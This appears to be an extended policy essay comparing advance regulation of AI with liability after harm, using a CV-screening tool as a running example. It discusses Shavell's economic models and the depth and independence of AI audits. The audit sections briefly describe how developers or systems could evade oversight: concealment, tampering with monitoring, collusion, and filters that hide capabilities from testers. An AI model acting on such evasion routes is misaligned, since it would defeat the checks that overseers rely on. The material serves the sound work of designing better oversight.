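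These figures cover only full impact statements, which agencies write for roughly 1% of the projects under the Act. Most projects get a much shorter review or none. Still, supporters of assessment chose this comparison themselves, so they can't dismiss it. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) describes how a duty to assess could turn into a requirement to get approval. A failed 2022 federal privacy bill would have made large data holders submit assessments of nearly all their algorithms to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which could have rejected the assessments.

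Thierer also objects that software changes too fast for audits. Developers update some systems weekly or even daily, so an audit could be out of date before the auditor finished it. He thinks that if this happened often, developers would move to countries with lighter rules, which he calls "global innovation arbitrage" on the Technology Liberation Front blog. The point about updates works well against a single approval before release, but less well against periodic audits, which exist because systems change.

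He also denies that an auditor can measure fairness or safety the way an accountant checks a ledger. He is right that no calculation can settle how much privacy or fairness is enough. But a judge who hears a discrimination claim has to answer the same question, so waiting for a lawsuit only changes who answers it and when.

Thierer also fears that whichever party held power could use compulsory audits to make social media companies favour its views, much as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US broadcasters, put pressure on stations. For decades the FCC sent them letters asking about programmes it disliked, a practice known as "regulation by raised eyebrow". The stations understood the threat to their licences and often changed the programmes. The danger is real for systems that rank or produce speech, though it is harder to see what a party would gain from auditing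 the CV tool. Regulators who act after harm can also put pressure on companies by choosing which ones to investigate.

Thierer still supports audits if they are voluntary. When the US government asked for views on AI accountability in 2023, he advised it in *Comments of the R Street Institute* to "encourage, but do not force" them. He would base audits on guidance from bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and have independent organisations certify companies that follow good practice, much as the British Standards Institution has awarded its Kitemark to products since 1903. Companies would take part because audits help them avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. A vendor that doesn't expect to be sued has less reason to pay for an audit, so voluntary auditing depends partly on how well liability law works.

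### Sunstein's case against strong precaution

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein uses the argument about delay against the strong precautionary principle, which demands proof of safety first. He points out that regulation is itself an action that can do damage. A country that refuses nuclear power may burn more coal. Testing a drug for longer protects patients from its side effects, but other patients may die waiting for it. Applied consistently, the principle forbids both releasing the drug and holding it back, so it gives no guidance.

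Sunstein argues that people think the principle does give guidance because they notice only some of the risks. They can easily imagine a new machine doing harm, while the harm it would have prevented is part of ordinary life and attracts little attention. In the CV example, a newspaper might report that software had treated the second group unfairly, but it probably wouldn't report that recruiters had treated the same group worse for years.

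One reply is to limit precaution to catastrophic or irreversible harm. Sunstein himself supports a version of this for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided the precautions don't cost too much or create equally grave risks. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) sets stricter conditions. He would choose the option with the least bad worst case only if decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about the gains they would give up, and face an unacceptable outcome under the other options.

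The CV tool doesn't meet these conditions, since an employer can measure its errors and stop using it. Software that controls a power grid comes closer to meeting them. But delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a medical tool. A government that limits precaution to cases that meet the conditions must still compare the harm a tool might do with the harm of delaying it.

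### What a claimant has to prove

How well governments can rely on lawsuits depends on what the law requires of a claimant. The table lists the main elements, under US law, of the three types of claim that matter most for AI.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | What the defendant can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and the breach caused damage that the law compensates | It owed her no duty, it took reasonable care, the harm would have happened anyway, or she was partly at fault |
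| Strict product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused injury or damage to property | The product wasn't defective, somebody altered or misused it, or something else caused the harm |
| Disparate impact | A particular employment practice causes a disparity and, if the employer justifies the practice, a less discriminatory alternative exists that the employer refuses to adopt | The statistics are wrong, or the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business |

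A rejected applicant who sues the vendor for negligence has trouble showing that it owed her a duty of care. The vendor deals only with the employer, and courts seldom make a company pay a stranger for a purely financial loss. Breach is easier to show, because a reasonable vendor would compare selection rates between groups when the test costs little and the harm is foreseeable. Her lawyer could use NIST's voluntary guidance as evidence of what careful companies do.

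Causation is even harder to prove. She must show a likelihood above 50% that she would have avoided the loss if the vendor had taken care. Without evidence about her own CV, the chance that she is one of the 60 people the tool wrongly passed over is only about 8%, even if bias explains the whole gap. She would then have to show what she lost, which is difficult because an interview might not have led to a job.

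Strict product liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the claimant must still prove a defect. US law recognises three kinds: a manufacturing defect, where one item differs from the intended design; a defective design; and an inadequate warning. Every copy of the CV tool is the same, so the applicant would have to challenge its design or its warnings. To prove a design defect, she would have to show in many courts that a reasonable alternative design was available, which is close to proving that the vendor was careless.

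The applicant would face two further obstacles regardless of the software's quality. US courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, although a revised EU directive expressly does. And product liability covers physical injury and property damage, while she has lost an opportunity to earn money. Her claim would almost certainly fail. A patient injured by a surgical robot would be in a much better position, because her injury is physical and her doctors can usually trace its cause.

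**Disparate impact.** Discrimination law fits the CV tool best. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the applicant must first identify a practice, here the ranking, and show that it causes a disparity. The tool just meets the four-fifths guideline, but that is only a rule of thumb, and courts also look at statistical significance. If the two groups' true selection rates were equal, a gap as large as 30% against 24% would occur by chance only about once in 400 times, so she probably has enough to open a case.

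The employer must then show that the ranking is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It might do so with a *validation study*, which tests whether the people the tool ranked highly went on to perform better at work. Even if the study is convincing, the applicant can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer as well. Suppose an expert finds that the tool predicts performance equally well when it ignores gaps in employment, and that it then recommends 280 people from the second group instead of 240. An employer that refuses to switch will probably lose. But the expert needs access to the tool and its data to run that test.

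A successful claimant under Title VII can get back pay and an order changing the practice, but she can get damages for distress only if the discrimination was intentional. She would normally sue the employer, and the Workday case concerns whether applicants can also sue the vendor. The applicant who took a year off with cancer may have a stronger claim under US disability law, which lets an individual challenge a criterion that screens her out because of her disability, regardless of group averages.

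Thierer is therefore right that existing law covers hiring software. However, a month before Thierer told Congress about the agencies' 2023 statement, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases a low priority. The statute hasn't changed and applicants can still sue, but they can rely less on help from the officials whose powers Thierer cited.

### What regulators can order after a violation

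The FTC can stop *deceptive* practices, which mislead consumers about something important to them. It can also stop *unfair* practices, which cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. If the CV vendor advertised its tool as free of bias without testing it, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive. It could order the vendor to withdraw the claim and test the tool before making another like it, but it usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind unless the company has also broken a more specific rule.

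Safety regulators can have products recalled. Thierer cites Tesla, which recalled about 362,000 cars in February 2023 because of faults in its Full Self-Driving software. The company could fix the faults with an over-the-air update. Such cheap, quick repairs strengthen the case for acting after harm occurs, at least for people the fault hasn't yet injured.

The FTC has also made companies delete models. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to destroy the models it had built with users' photos, as well as the photos it had wrongly kept. The agency said Everalbum had misled users about its use of facial recognition. Deleting only the photos would have let the company keep what it had gained from using them. In 2023 the FTC banned Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, from using facial recognition for security for five years, and told it to delete the images it had collected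 and any models made from them. The agency said Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid had started using the technology in 2012 and stopped in 2020, three years before the ban.

Deletion would be an appropriate remedy if the CV vendor had obtained its training data dishonestly. If the data were lawful but the ranking unfair, an order to correct the model would make more sense. Deletion is also useless against a model that other people have already downloaded.

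Kretschmer and colleagues want developers and deployers to have a general duty to quickly fix unlawful results from systems that developers keep updating. Developers couldn't use contracts to pass this duty on to their customers. To comply, a company would have to know what data it had used and how to retrain its system, so liability would encourage some of the record-keeping that the EU AI Act requires in advance.

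One proposal would divide liability according to the cause of the problem. If a CV-screening tool failed because the job market had changed since its training, the developer would be liable. If applicants had learned to fool it by filling their CVs with keywords, the developer and the employer would share liability for a tool that was still learning from new data. In the same situation, the employer alone would be liable for a tool that the developer had delivered once and never updated.

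### How far the early internet is a guide

Thierer's main evidence that permissionless innovation works is the internet. In the 1990s Congress let companies start online businesses without a licence, and by 2022 the US digital economy had annual output of more than $4 trillion and employed 8.9 million people. In September 2025, StateScoop reported, he urged Congress to "work the same magic for AI" and offered the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a model. That law banned new state taxes on internet access for three years, and Congress later made the ban permanent.

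As with the early internet, many uses of general-purpose AI are hard to assess before anyone has built them. An official in 1995 who had to approve online services in advance could hardly have assessed search engines or video sites, and might have blocked some that turned out well. Developers can also correct an AI system after release, as they can a website, whereas a drug can't be corrected once someone has swallowed it.

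The growth of the US internet is much weaker evidence for liability, because US law often removed liability too. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service isn't treated as the publisher of what its users post. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user had posted advertisements for T-shirts that mocked the victims of the Oklahoma City bombing, with Kenneth Zeran's phone number on them. Zeran received many threatening calls and repeatedly told the company about the posts, but the court held that he couldn't sue it. Copyright law and the EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 gave services less protection, which a service could lose if it learned of illegal material and left it up. Making AI developers pay for the harm they cause would be stricter than the system under which the US internet grew.

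Some of Thierer's statements raise the question of how much liability he wants. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* quotes him attacking a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, partly for its "open-ended liability provisions". He can consistently defend existing legal claims and oppose new ones. But existing claims in negligence and product liability would do little for the rejected applicant, so anyone who opposes advance checks because people can sue should be willing to consider improving liability law.

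It is also unclear whether light rules caused the internet's success. The EU also protected online services from most liability for what users posted, yet it produced far fewer large internet companies than the United States. Thierer blames other European regulation, but the United States also had more venture capital and a large market with one main language. The Internet Tax Freedom Act is a particularly poor guide to what happens when governments forgo safety checks, because it was a ban on new taxes.

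The CV tool also differs from an early website because applicants can't switch to another one. Thierer expects competition to discipline careless developers, and someone who disliked a website in 1996 could use a different one. But the vendor's customer is the employer, which may be happy with the tool even if it rejects good applicants, since the employer never meets them.

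## The case for using both, and the economics behind it

The CV vendor can treat applicants badly without losing customers, so the pressure to take care has to come from regulators or courts. Economists long treated regulation and liability as substitutes and recommended whichever was cheaper to run. In the 1980s Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, and others showed that a combination is often better, and that a safety rule can be less strict if companies also expect to pay for the harm they cause.

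### Shavell's four tests

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two systems on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He gives examples in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983).

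Knowledge matters because whoever decides how much care to take should understand the danger. Someone cutting down a tree in his garden knows far more than any agency could about whether it will hit the neighbour's garage, so the law leaves the decision to him and makes him pay for any damage. But an agency can easily find out how to pasteurise milk, and it may understand the health effects of a chemical better than the factory that uses it. The CV vendor knows its model best, and the employer knows the job, but a regulator might know more than either about how similar tools have failed elsewhere.

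A firm is *judgment-proof* if it couldn't pay the damages a court would award. The owner of a dam or a hotel can cause losses larger than everything it owns, so the threat of damages only partly deters it. The CV vendor could easily pay one applicant, but perhaps not every applicant its software has ranked unfairly.

Firms can also escape lawsuits. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, the harm may appear only years later, or each victim may lose too little to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile. Shavell gives the example of a lung cancer that might have come from the patient's workplace, X-rays or natural causes. The rejected applicant has the same difficulty identifying the cause.

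Liability costs less to run than audits and impact assessments before deployment, because courts get involved only after harm, while a regulator has to check careful companies as well as careless ones.

For the CV tool, knowledge and running costs favour lawsuits, but the ease of escaping a lawsuit favours regulation. The choice depends on more than how dangerous a system is. A surgical robot can kill, but the patient's family knows who made it, has a strong reason to sue, and can probably collect. By these tests, liability may control the risk from the robot better than the risk from the CV tool. Death raises a further problem, because money can't fully make up for it. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that negligence law alone is inefficient in such cases, at least where potential victims can affect their own exposure to the risk, and that combining liability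 with regulation may be best.

### What a firm gains by taking care

Shavell's model puts numbers on all the tests except running costs. A firm spends *x* on care and has an accident with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. An accident does harm *h*. Society wants the lowest total of the cost of care and the expected harm:

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

The firm counts the harm only as far as it expects to pay for it. If victims sue with probability *q* and the firm owns assets worth *a*, then under strict liability it minimises

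*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *a*)

where min(*h*, *a*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because a court can't collect more than the firm has.

Suppose a precaution costs €2 million and cuts the chance of a €100 million harm from 5% to 1%. It reduces expected harm by €4 million, so it is worth taking for society as a whole. But if victims would sue only 30% of the time, it saves the firm just €1.2 million in expected damages, and the firm skips it. A firm that would certainly be sued but has only €40 million in assets saves €1.6 million and also skips it. With both problems at once, the saving falls to €480,000. In this example, the firm takes the precaution only if the probability of being sued times the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets, *q* × min(*h*, *a*), is at least €50 million.

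The judgment-proof problem gets worse as the possible harm grows. A firm with €40 million has the same incentive to prevent a €100 million disaster as a €1 billion one, since either would bankrupt it. It may also start risky projects that it would avoid if it had to bear their full cost. Compulsory insurance or punitive damages can help, but only in some cases.

Negligence gives a slightly stronger incentive, because a firm that takes reasonable care pays nothing even if an accident happens. By taking care, the firm with €40 million would avoid its whole expected bill of €2 million (5% of €40 million), which just covers the cost of the precaution. A firm with ample assets and a 30% chance of being sued would avoid only €1.5 million, so it would still skip the precaution.

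### One rule for firms that differ

A regulator can require the precaution regardless of who would sue or what the firm owns, but it is hard to know which firms need it. Suppose four of five firms could do only €10 million of harm each, so the precaution reduces the expected harm from each of them by €400,000. Requiring it of all five costs €10 million and reduces expected harm by €5.6 million, a net loss to society of €4.4 million. Requiring it only of the one dangerous firm would produce a net gain of €2 million.

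When liability works, only that firm takes the precaution, and no official has to identify it. The dangerous firm buys the precaution because it expects to save €4 million, and the other four don't because they expect to save only €400,000 each. Each firm only has to know its own risks. This is Shavell's main argument for liability, and it fails when the dangerous firm can't pay or doesn't expect to be sued.

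If the regulator can't tell the firms apart, its best option is to set the level of care that suits a firm of average risk. The average harm here is €28 million, for which the precaution saves €1.12 million, so the best single rule is not to require it. In general, a uniform rule makes safer firms take too much care and lets more dangerous ones take too little. Shavell finds that regulation works better than liability when firms pose similar risks, when few victims sue, or when firms have few assets.

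The EU AI Act tries to solve the problem by classifying systems by their use. This is better than treating all software alike, but two CV-screening tools subject to the same legal duties may differ greatly in how many people they rank and how serious their errors are.

### Why liability allows a milder rule

When a government uses both systems, every firm must meet a minimum standard and also pay for harm it causes. Each firm then takes the precautions the rule requires or those the threat of damages makes worthwhile, whichever are greater. Lowering the minimum would lead every firm to cut back if there were no liability, but with liability only the safer firms cut back, and the old minimum was too strict for many of them. The threat of damages keeps the more dangerous firms as careful as before. The regulator can therefore set the minimum with only the safer firms in mind.

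Shavell works through a case in which firms could do $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and each extra $10 spent on care cuts the chance of an accident by about 63%. A rule used alone should require about $86 of care. If firms have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, liability alone does better than that rule. The best combination of the two does better still, and it requires only $70 of care. That minimum affects only the firms that could do less than about $13,000 of harm.

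If each firm has $60,000 in assets and victims sue half the time, the $86 rule works better than liability, and adding liability to it changes nothing because no firm takes more care than the rule requires. The differences in this example are small. On Shavell's figures, the average cost of care and harm together is about $95 per firm with strong liability, $96 with the rule and $99 with weak liability.

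Using both is not always best. If every victim sues and every firm can pay, liability alone gives the right result and a regulatory minimum only adds cost. If firms have very little to fear from lawsuits, regulation alone prevents as much harm as the combination. Lawsuits would still compensate some victims in the second case, but a loss adds the same amount to Shavell's total whether the victim or the firm bears it.

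In a second version of his example, only the regulator knows the size of one part of the harm, which firms expect to be $10,000. If it is really $20,000, the best minimum alongside liability rises from $70 to $81, because firms are underestimating the danger. If it is zero, the best minimum is zero, since firms are already too cautious. An agency might have this kind of knowledge if it collected incident reports from every vendor of hiring software, but without any such information it would not have this reason to intervene.

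### When firms can't predict the court

In Shavell's model, liability falls short because some firms escape lawsuits or can't pay. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) gives another reason to combine the two systems, which applies even to a rich firm whose victims always sue.

Under negligence, a firm that knew exactly how much care the court would demand would take that much and no more. But the court decides after the accident, so the firm has to guess. Its expected cost is

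*C*(*x*) + *A*(*x*)*R*(*x*)

where *C* is the cost of care, *A* the expected harm and *R* the probability that the court will call that level of care inadequate. More care helps the firm in two ways. It makes accidents rarer or less serious, which Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen call the "injury effect" in their 1987 working paper, and it improves the firm's chance of avoiding liability, which they call the "liability effect".

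The table gives an invented example with three levels of care. Amounts are in millions of euros, and the percentages are the firm's estimates of how likely a court would be to find it careless.

| Care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Firm's cost, court fairly predictable | Firm's cost, court unpredictable | Firm's cost, court unpredictable, basic care compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
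| Basic | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.00 (100%) | 2.65 (55%) | 3.75 (92%) |
| Proper | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.75 (50%) | 2.75 (50%) | 3.25 (83%) |
| Extra | 2.6 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 2.60 (0%) | 3.10 (45%) | 3.43 (75%) |

Proper care is best for society. When the court is fairly predictable, the firm chooses extra care, because spending a little more removes the risk of liability. When the court is unpredictable, extra spending hardly changes the firm's chance of being held liable, so it chooses basic care and accepts the risk.

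The last column shows what happens when a regulator makes basic care compulsory. Before the rule, the firm saw a 40% chance that the court would accept even less than basic care. It can now rule that out, so its chance of losing at each level of care goes up, and proper care becomes the cheapest choice even though the law requires only basic care. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson conclude that a minimum used alongside negligence should usually be lower than the level of care society wants. A minimum used alone would have to be set at that level.

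Their argument supports a minimum only where firms would otherwise do too little, because a minimum makes matters worse if firms are already overcautious. The working paper gives genetic engineering as an example of an area where the legal standard was very uncertain, and car accidents as one where it was well established. Hiring software is more like genetic engineering, because courts have barely begun to decide what a careful vendor does. The argument for a minimum could weaken as they rule on more cases.

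The result also depends on how firms interpret the rule. Kolstad and his co-authors assume that a minimum makes firms expect courts to demand more. If courts instead treated compliance as proof of reasonable care, the firm in the example could do only the basic minimum. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also found a gap in the proof. The formula uses average harm across all cases, but harm may be higher than average in cases where a court finds a firm careless. They closed the gap by assuming that courts award the damages a firm could have expected in advance, and that the chance of an accident doesn't depend on the court's view of the case.

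Unpredictable courts can also discourage useful products. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that some firms never enter the market because courts make mistakes and firms can't predict how lawsuits will end. A safety standard can draw these firms in if complying with it reduces or, in some situations, removes the penalties they face. Under these conditions, a clear rule could encourage innovation, although Thierer and other supporters of light regulation usually see advance rules as slowing it.

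### Versions of the argument for AI

In *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, Herbosch argues that governments don't have to choose between safety and innovation. He compares the EU AI Act with the ten-year suspension of state AI rules that the US Senate rejected in 2025, and thinks both fail by their own standards.

His main criticism of the AI Act is that it fits poorly with the law on liability and discrimination. A court in a negligence case weighs the cost of a precaution against the likelihood and size of the harm, much as in Shavell's formula. If a system is very accurate, the court may accept less human oversight. The Act instead sets separate requirements for accuracy, oversight and transparency, and applies them to systems with a listed use even when the actual risk is low. It also leaves out systems that can do similar harm but have no listed use. A vendor may therefore comply with the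 Act and still lose a discrimination case.

A suspension of state rules would have avoided these costs but left injured people unable to prove their claims. Herbosch argues that the suspension would not have been neutral. It would have blocked laws such as Illinois's requirement that employers tell applicants when they use AI, and left courts to settle the standard of care slowly and perhaps differently in each state.

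Herbosch prefers what he calls a *Pareto principle* for AI, after the observation that a small share of causes often produces most of the results. Governments would focus on cheap procedural duties, such as recording how a system performed in tests and what the developer did to improve it, and would connect these duties to existing legal claims. The records would help an applicant prove her case or an honest vendor defend itself. They would also keep regulators informed as more capable systems appeared.

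The five firms show why this might work. Suppose that they all have ample assets, that victims sue only 30% of the time because they lack evidence, and that keeping good records costs each firm €100,000 and raises that rate to 60%. The dangerous firm now expects the precaution to save it €2.4 million, so it pays the €2 million. The other four still have no reason to take the precaution. Society spends €500,000 on records and €2 million on the precaution and avoids €4 million of harm, for a gain of €1.5 million. This is most of the benefit of identifying the dangerous firm, without needing an official to identify it.

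But if the dangerous firm owns only €40 million, the precaution saves it just €960,000, and the records achieve nothing. Herbosch's approach therefore works better for harms that victims struggle to prove than for harms that companies can't pay for. He also offers little evidence that record-keeping is cheap, and if it cost each firm €400,000 instead, the whole gain would disappear.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, are more worried that companies will treat paperwork as a substitute for safety. In their model, an AI vendor decides how auditable to make its system and how much to spend on reducing harm, and the buyer then decides how closely to monitor the system. The vendor makes the system only as auditable as buyers require, and spends on reducing harm only to the extent that it fears someone will find evidence against it. Once the buyer has built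 the system into its work and can't easily switch, it has less to gain from finding problems, so it monitors less and the vendor does less too. Burnat and Davidson call this *proxy compliance*, where the vendor meets the visible requirement but does too little about the harm.

In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the vendor cuts it to 37%. Making it easier to switch lowers it to 27%, and adding a strong right to independent audit lowers it to zero. The zero depends on the numbers assumed in the example, and no real audit could guarantee it. The more useful result is that the gains come from evidence the vendor doesn't control.

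Burnat and Davidson also find that liability tied to outcomes makes the vendor reduce harm, however little its documents reveal. This holds only if somebody notices the harm and connects it to the vendor. Liability would work for the surgical robot, but the vendor of the CV tool could escape suit, which is the problem Shavell describes.

Judging a vendor by outcomes can also punish it for bad luck. Gillis and colleagues note that this risk is smaller when the training data closely resemble later applicants. A CV tool trained on one employer's staff and sold to a hundred others doesn't meet that condition, so a regulator has more reason to examine the model itself.

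### What the models leave out

Regulators make mistakes. In Shavell's model, the regulator can't tell firms apart but knows the overall range of risks and chooses the best possible rule. Kolstad and his co-authors assume that the regulator sets and enforces its minimum without error, and acknowledge that mistakes would complicate their case. In the example with five firms, society gains €2 million if an official correctly picks out the dangerous firm and loses €1.6 million if she picks the wrong one. She has to be right about 44% of the time to break even, and a random guess would be right 20% of the time. Courts make mistakes too, so this is a reason to compare the two kinds of error.

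Shavell suggests that society's choices between liability and regulation roughly match his theory, but he warns that interest groups also influence them. A large vendor might lobby for a costly testing rule that it already meets and its smaller rivals can't afford, or for a very weak rule along with a law that protects anyone who complies from lawsuits. The second outcome would defeat the purpose of combining the two systems, because the required minimum is supposed to be low only when companies can still be sued.

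Finally, the models measure all costs and benefits in money. Kaminski objects that risk regulation handles dignity and individual rights badly, and the same objection applies to these models. If correcting a biased ranking cost the vendor €3 million and spared applicants losses worth €2 million, leaving the bias in place would be the better choice under the models. But Herbosch points out that neither European nor US discrimination law lets an employer justify a discriminatory effect merely by showing that the system saves money.

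## What counts as adequate evidence in an audit

In Burnat and Davidson's model, the vendor takes the most care when an independent auditor can gather evidence that the vendor doesn't control. Real auditors differ greatly in how much they can gather. One might report finding no problems after typing questions into a chatbot for three weeks, and another might report the same after a year inside the company.

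### The parts of an audit conclusion

Suppose an auditor of the CV tool writes, "We have reasonable assurance, from the vendor's records of 2,000 applications, that the tool's impact ratio was at least 0.8 between January and June. The vendor paid us a fixed fee and we have no other business with it." The *claim* is what she says is true, here about one tool over six months. The *criterion* is the standard she applies, a ratio of 0.8. The *evidence* is the vendor's records. The *assurance level* is how confident she is, and her *independence* depends on her ties to the vendor.

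Auditors in other industries usually offer one of two levels of assurance, neither of which is a guarantee. With *limited assurance*, the auditor says only that she noticed nothing wrong. With *reasonable assurance*, she says that positive evidence supports the claim.

The criterion is often missing in AI audits. Verma and colleagues point out that financial auditors share established tools and measures, which AI auditors lack. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the field of AI assurance, which includes audits and similar checks, as fragmented and largely ad hoc. One auditor could test the CV tool for accuracy and another for bias, and both could truthfully say that it had passed an audit.

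Readers can also take a claim to cover more than it does. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, in which the auditor is right about what she examined but wrong about the company's risk. She might examine a developer's public model while staff use a more dangerous one internally. The developer might loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool the week after she leaves. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when other software combines many of its answers. Thieves might reach the model through the company's research computers even if its public website is well protected. The CV tool has the same problem on a smaller scale whenever an employer changes its cut-off.

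### Following a procedure and being safe

It is much easier to check that a company ran every test its policy requires than to check that its system is safe. To check compliance with the policy, an auditor needs the policy, the test records and the name of whoever approved the release. But the policy may require too little. If the CV vendor's policy is to compare men with women before each release, an auditor can confirm that the vendor made the comparison every time, but the tool may still discriminate by race.

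*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a forum post about New York's law on frontier models, separates four jobs an assessor could do. The assessor could check that the developer follows its own safety framework, repeat the developer's tests to make sure it hasn't picked only favorable ones, attack the safeguards as a criminal would, or judge whether the framework would control the risks if the developer followed it perfectly. A law that requires only the compliance check lets the developer choose the standard it is judged against.

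*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes conformity assessments from investigations by researchers and journalists, who look for harm whether or not a rule covers it. Its examples of harm include Rotterdam's welfare fraud detection system, which was biased against immigrants.

Procedural audits are still worth having. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), a US digital rights group, notes that an assessment against a defined standard can lead directly to action, such as requiring repairs or barring a product from the market. Vague worries about harm rarely lead to such action. An auditor can also assess both the process and the results, and report on them separately. The prototype in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) has a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions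 to find out whether they did it, and a rubric that grades the process and the results. A careful vendor with a bad tool would then get a good mark for process and a bad mark for results.

### What an auditor can learn from each kind of access

With *black-box access*, an auditor can only give a system inputs and read its outputs. She could give the CV tool pairs of CVs identical except for a year's gap in employment, and see how much the gap lowers the ranking. This test provides direct evidence about the system, and she can repeat it as often as she likes. For these reasons, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the least an auditor should accept.

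Querying a model gives stronger evidence when it reveals a capability than when it doesn't. If a model writes working instructions for a weapon, the auditor knows it can, but if it doesn't, the auditor may have asked badly. Testers limited to the public version also face filters that may block answers the model could give. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can reduce this problem without revealing the model's internals by switching off the filters, supplying a version that doesn't refuse requests, and letting testers read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. That reasoning can show whether the model was unable to do a task or just declined.

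*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to see more than a model's answers. With *white-box access*, an auditor can study the numbers inside the model, use them to design stronger attacks, and train the model a little more to see whether hidden abilities emerge. *Grey-box access* provides only some of the model's internal information, such as the probability it assigned to each possible next word. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who sees only the answers may need tens of thousands of attempts to find it, while one who sees the probabilities may need far fewer.

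White-box access has limits too. Nobody can yet determine a large model's intentions by examining its internals, so a clean result is only as reliable as the methods used. Examining the CV tool's internals also wouldn't show whether an employer's staff ignore its warnings.

Developers worry that deeper access will lead to theft. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes a compromise called *de facto white-box* access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but can't copy it. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute have tried software for this kind of access on secure hardware, but as of January 2026 only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

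Internal test results, incident reports and staff interviews can show what the company knew, which querying the system or inspecting its internals cannot. They might reveal that the CV vendor ran a fairness test in March, disliked the result and dropped the test. They can also show who has the power to stop a release. But written records may be inaccurate or incomplete, and Verma and colleagues found that developers often treat documentation as optional and time-consuming. An auditor therefore needs records to decide what to test, and also needs the test results to check whether the records are reliable.

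Access is also of little use if testers don't have enough time. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers often get days instead of weeks. The UK institute and Apollo Research, a non-governmental evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Testers in a hurry can't repair a faulty test or run it again, so they may miss a dangerous ability or report one that isn't there.

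The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. Black-box access with a little information might be enough for a minor update. A large jump in ability might need grey-box access with substantial information, and a test that decides whether the model is released might need white-box access with comprehensive information. This order seems sensible, although the developer may not know how large the jump is until somebody has tested the model.

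### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and scope in a scale of four *AI Assurance Levels* for frontier developers.

| Level | What the auditor does | What she can find | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Queries one system for a few weeks or months and reads selected documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that need skilled prompting, systems she doesn't know about, and any deliberate concealment |
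| 2. Moderate | Spends months on one or more systems with partial access to their internals, interviews staff and repeats some company tests | Sloppiness, cherry-picked results, and policies that staff don't follow | Problems in areas she didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Monitors the company for years with full access to its models and decisions | Most concealment, and large training runs that the company hasn't disclosed | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion |
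| 4. Very high | Verifies continuously, inspects hardware and makes unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At levels 1 and 2, auditors can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch lies. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they judged that only level 1 was achievable. They expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, and level 3 perhaps by early 2027 if investment began soon.

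At level 1 of the scale, the auditor takes most of what the company tells her on trust. This is a problem for anyone who wants an approval gate for frontier models, because a regulator that approves a model on such evidence relies partly on the developer's own word, as it would under self-assessment. That may be acceptable when mistakes would do little harm, but people usually want a gate because they think the harm could be serious.

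### Who the auditor works for

Hartmann and colleagues call an audit *first-party* if the company's own staff do it, *second-party* if a contractor does it, and *third-party* only if the auditor has no contract with the company. By this strict definition, many audits that companies describe as third-party are second-party, including the one by the CV auditor who works for a fixed fee.

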